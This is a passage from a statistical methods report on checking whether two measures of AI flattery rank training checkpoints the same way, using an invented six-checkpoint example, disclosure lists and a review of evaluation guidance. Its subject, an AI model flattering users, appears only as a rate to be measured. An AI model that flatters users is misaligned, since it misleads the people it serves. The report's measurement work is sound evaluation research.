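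Planning ahead can also make a stronger claim possible. Suppose the developer had decided beforehand to claim only that the sources agree on every pair at least three places apart in training order. There are six such pairs, and both sources resolve all of them at 1.96. This claim needs no correction for the number of pairs, because the developer makes it only if every pair passes. If the sources really ordered one of the pairs differently, the developer could make the claim only if that pair passed by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time. The developer can't adopt this rule now, after seeing the table.

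### A model paragraph

A paper could report the invented example like this:

> We compared two measures of flattery on six checkpoints, C1 to C6, from one training run with one seed. We chose the checkpoints before scoring, at intervals of 2,000 steps. On a test of 400 prompts, the checkpoints flattered the user in 12%, 15%, 16%, 21%, 22% and 30% of replies (standard errors 1.6 to 2.3 points). In 400 labelled conversations per checkpoint, the rates were 8%, 11%, 10%, 14%, 17% and 16% (standard errors 1.4 to 1.9 points). Kendall's tau is 0.73, with 13 concordant and two discordant pairs (exact two-sided p = 0.056). Even if the true orders were identical, noise would lower the expected tau to about 0.75. The 90% interval for the tau between the true orders runs from −0.47 to 1. It includes values above and below 0.60, which we had set as the smallest useful agreement, so we can't tell from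 these data whether the measures agree on the full order. After correction for 15 pairs, both measures place C1 below C5 and C6, and they don't clearly contradict each other on any pair. Ranking the checkpoints by training step also gives a tau of 0.73 with the conversation ranking, so a shared trend could explain the agreement. These results apply to the six saved checkpoints and not to other runs of the recipe.

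A one-sentence report should keep the verdict, the number of checkpoints, tau with its interval, and the step-count baseline. Without the baseline, readers would probably take the 0.73 as evidence that the prompt test measures flattery.

The developer can write most of this paragraph before the experiment, leaving blanks for the results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from public bodies in nine countries and the EU through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends a similar practice, preregistration. It describes this as reviewing and approving both the experiments and a draft report of the results before work on the model begins.

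### What to disclose

The rest of the information can go in a table or an appendix:

- **Checkpoints:** their number and spacing, how the developer chose them, and any that the developer left out.
- **Prompts:** how many there are, where they come from, which wordings the developer used, and whether every checkpoint answered the same ones.
- **Answers:** the sampling settings, the number of answers per prompt, and the software and hardware.
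- **Seeds:** the number of training seeds, listed separately from any seeds used for sampling answers.
- **Grader:** the person or model that judged the replies, the instructions, the results of any check against human labels, and whether both sources share a grader.
- **Statistics:** the coefficient, the tie rule, the threshold, and whether the test is one-sided or two-sided.
- **Behaviours:** how many the developer tested, including those with poor agreement.

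Hardware is on the list because it can change scores noticeably. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran the same models on five computer clusters. One model's score on AIME 2024, a maths competition with 30 problems, differed by up to 8 points between clusters. A developer who scores early checkpoints on one system and late ones on another could mistake such a difference for a change in behaviour.

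Every figure after a ± sign also needs a definition. Hochlehnert and colleagues report a score of 28.7 ± 4.8 for one model on the same 30 problems, where 4.8 is the standard deviation over ten repeats with different sampling seeds. The standard error of the average on these 30 problems is 4.8/√10, or 1.5 points. As an estimate of the model's score on similar problems in general, the average has a standard error of about 6.9 points, because the choice of problems adds a variance of about 45 squared points. A reader who doesn't know which of these three figures follows the ± sign can't judge whether another model is better.

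According to a checklist for conference authors reprinted in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), authors should state which sources of variation their error bars cover, how they calculated the bars, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. The checklist also warns against symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, such as a tau above 1.

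*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) gives a good example by specifying that its ± values are standard deviations across training seeds, calculated by dividing by the number of seeds rather than by one fewer. This matters when there are few seeds. With four, it makes the standard deviation 13% smaller.

### How published guidance differs

Guidance from 2024 to 2026 consistently recommends reporting a score with a measure of its uncertainty, but most of it is about the ability of finished models. Miller's 2024 guide gives standard errors for a model's score and for the difference between two models' scores. Comparing checkpoint rankings requires both, plus a rule for combining many differences into one conclusion about whether the rankings agree.

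Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten sampling seeds on small tests, which reduces only the noise from randomness in the answers. They also advise tuning settings separately for each model, including the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Separate tuning suits a comparison of each model's best performance. A developer ranking checkpoints by flattery should instead use the same settings for all of them, because a higher temperature at one checkpoint could change its flattery rate even if the weights stayed the same.

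In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated tests. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft names two sources of random variation, the sampling of answers and of test items. It also suggests publishing results for individual items, which would let readers calculate paired standard errors themselves. Neither source of variation covers checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise or seed noise.

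The Princeton researchers want evaluators to run every task several times and report how much the results vary. They ran each task five times in their own study of 14 models.

A second NIST report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026), separates a model's accuracy on the exact questions of a test from its accuracy on similar questions. Developers should make the same distinction. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. In the invented example, C5's standard error is 1.4 points for these exact 400 prompts and 2.1 points for prompts like them. The model paragraph uses the larger figure because readers care about flattery beyond these 400 prompts.

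Like this report, the International Network's guidance, published in July 2026, recommends standard errors or intervals, a power analysis to choose the number of items, and a check of automatic graders against human judgements. But it leaves out tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which would include tests for flattery, and it doesn't cover how to interpret results.

The guidance recommends that evaluators who adjust their prompts use separate items for this, typically 70% to 80% of the total, and report results only on the remaining 20% to 30%. In a small test of 400 prompts, that would leave 80 to 120 for the ranking and raise C5's standard error from 2.1 points to between 3.8 and 4.6. According to the guidance, these shares are a rule of thumb, and the absolute number of items matters more. A developer who fixes the prompts in advance doesn't need the split.

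### Deciding what to buy next

If the verdict is that the data can't tell, the report should show which kind of new data would help most.

| Problem in the report | What to buy | What won't solve it |
|---|---|---|
| One or both sources leave many pairs unresolved | More prompts or conversations, starting with the noisier source | More checkpoints between the existing ones |
| The step count agrees with source B as well as source A does | New training runs, compared at the same step | More prompts for the same run |
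| Even a perfect match can't pass the exact test | More checkpoints, saved over a longer stretch of training | More prompts |

In the invented example, three pairs are resolved only in source A and no pair is resolved only in source B, so source B, the labelled conversations, is the weaker source. If the measured gaps were the true ones, reaching a z of 1.96 in source B would need about 930 conversations per checkpoint for C2 and C4, about 2,450 for C4 and C6, and about 10,600 for C5 and C6.

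Concluding that the two sources agree on the full order would also take far more data. The smallest useful tau is 0.60, so the results must rule out more than three discordant pairs. Under Tukey's threshold, this would take about 2,100 separate prompts and 5,200 conversations per checkpoint, even if the measured gaps stayed exactly the same. Only three pairs would then remain unresolved in either source: C2 and C3 in both, C4 and C5 in source A, and C5 and C6 in source B.

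Even this much labelling wouldn't rule out a shared trend. To do that, the developer should spend the money on training runs with new seeds instead. Labelling 400 conversations from each of ten runs at the same stage of training takes 4,000 labels, compared with 31,200 for six checkpoints with 5,200 each. The training costs extra, and the runs may be too similar to rank.

Adding checkpoints is the right choice if the developer has only four, or has six and wants to test 20 behaviours with a Bonferroni correction.

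### Common misreadings

Some papers give fixed labels to values of tau. *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 11 language models on 15 tests and averaged the tau values between each test and the others in its field. It calls an average above 0.7 high consistency, 0.4 to 0.7 moderate and below 0.4 low. These labels are convenient for describing tests that all rank the same 11 models, but they don't apply to a handful of checkpoints.

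By these labels, the 0.73 in the invented example is high, although we can't establish from the data that the two sources agree on the full order. In the earlier calculations, noise lowered the average tau to 0.67 (moderate) for two sources with identical true orders, and a shared trend raised it to 0.90 (high) for two unrelated behaviours.

Noise may also affect the labels in the original study. AIME 2024 had an average tau of 0.52 with the other maths tests, the lowest of the five. It has only 30 problems, so its noisy scores could explain part of the disagreement. Qian and colleagues also use different labels for another average tau, which measures how stable a ranking is when the questions change. They call a value of 0.45 low for stability but moderate for agreement between tests.

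A fixed minimum difference between scores can mislead in the same way. Qian and colleagues treat a gap of more than 2 percentage points as meaningful on every test. On AIME 2024, one more correct answer changes a score by 3.3 points, so any two models with different scores exceed that threshold. A developer can set a minimum gap that matters, but has to compare it with the interval for the difference, not just with the measured gap.

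Two checkpoints can be separated even when their confidence intervals overlap, although readers sometimes assume they can't. In source A, the 95% intervals for C5 (17.9% to 26.1%) and C6 (25.5% to 34.5%) overlap slightly, but the difference between the two checkpoints has a z of 2.6, above the 1.96 threshold.
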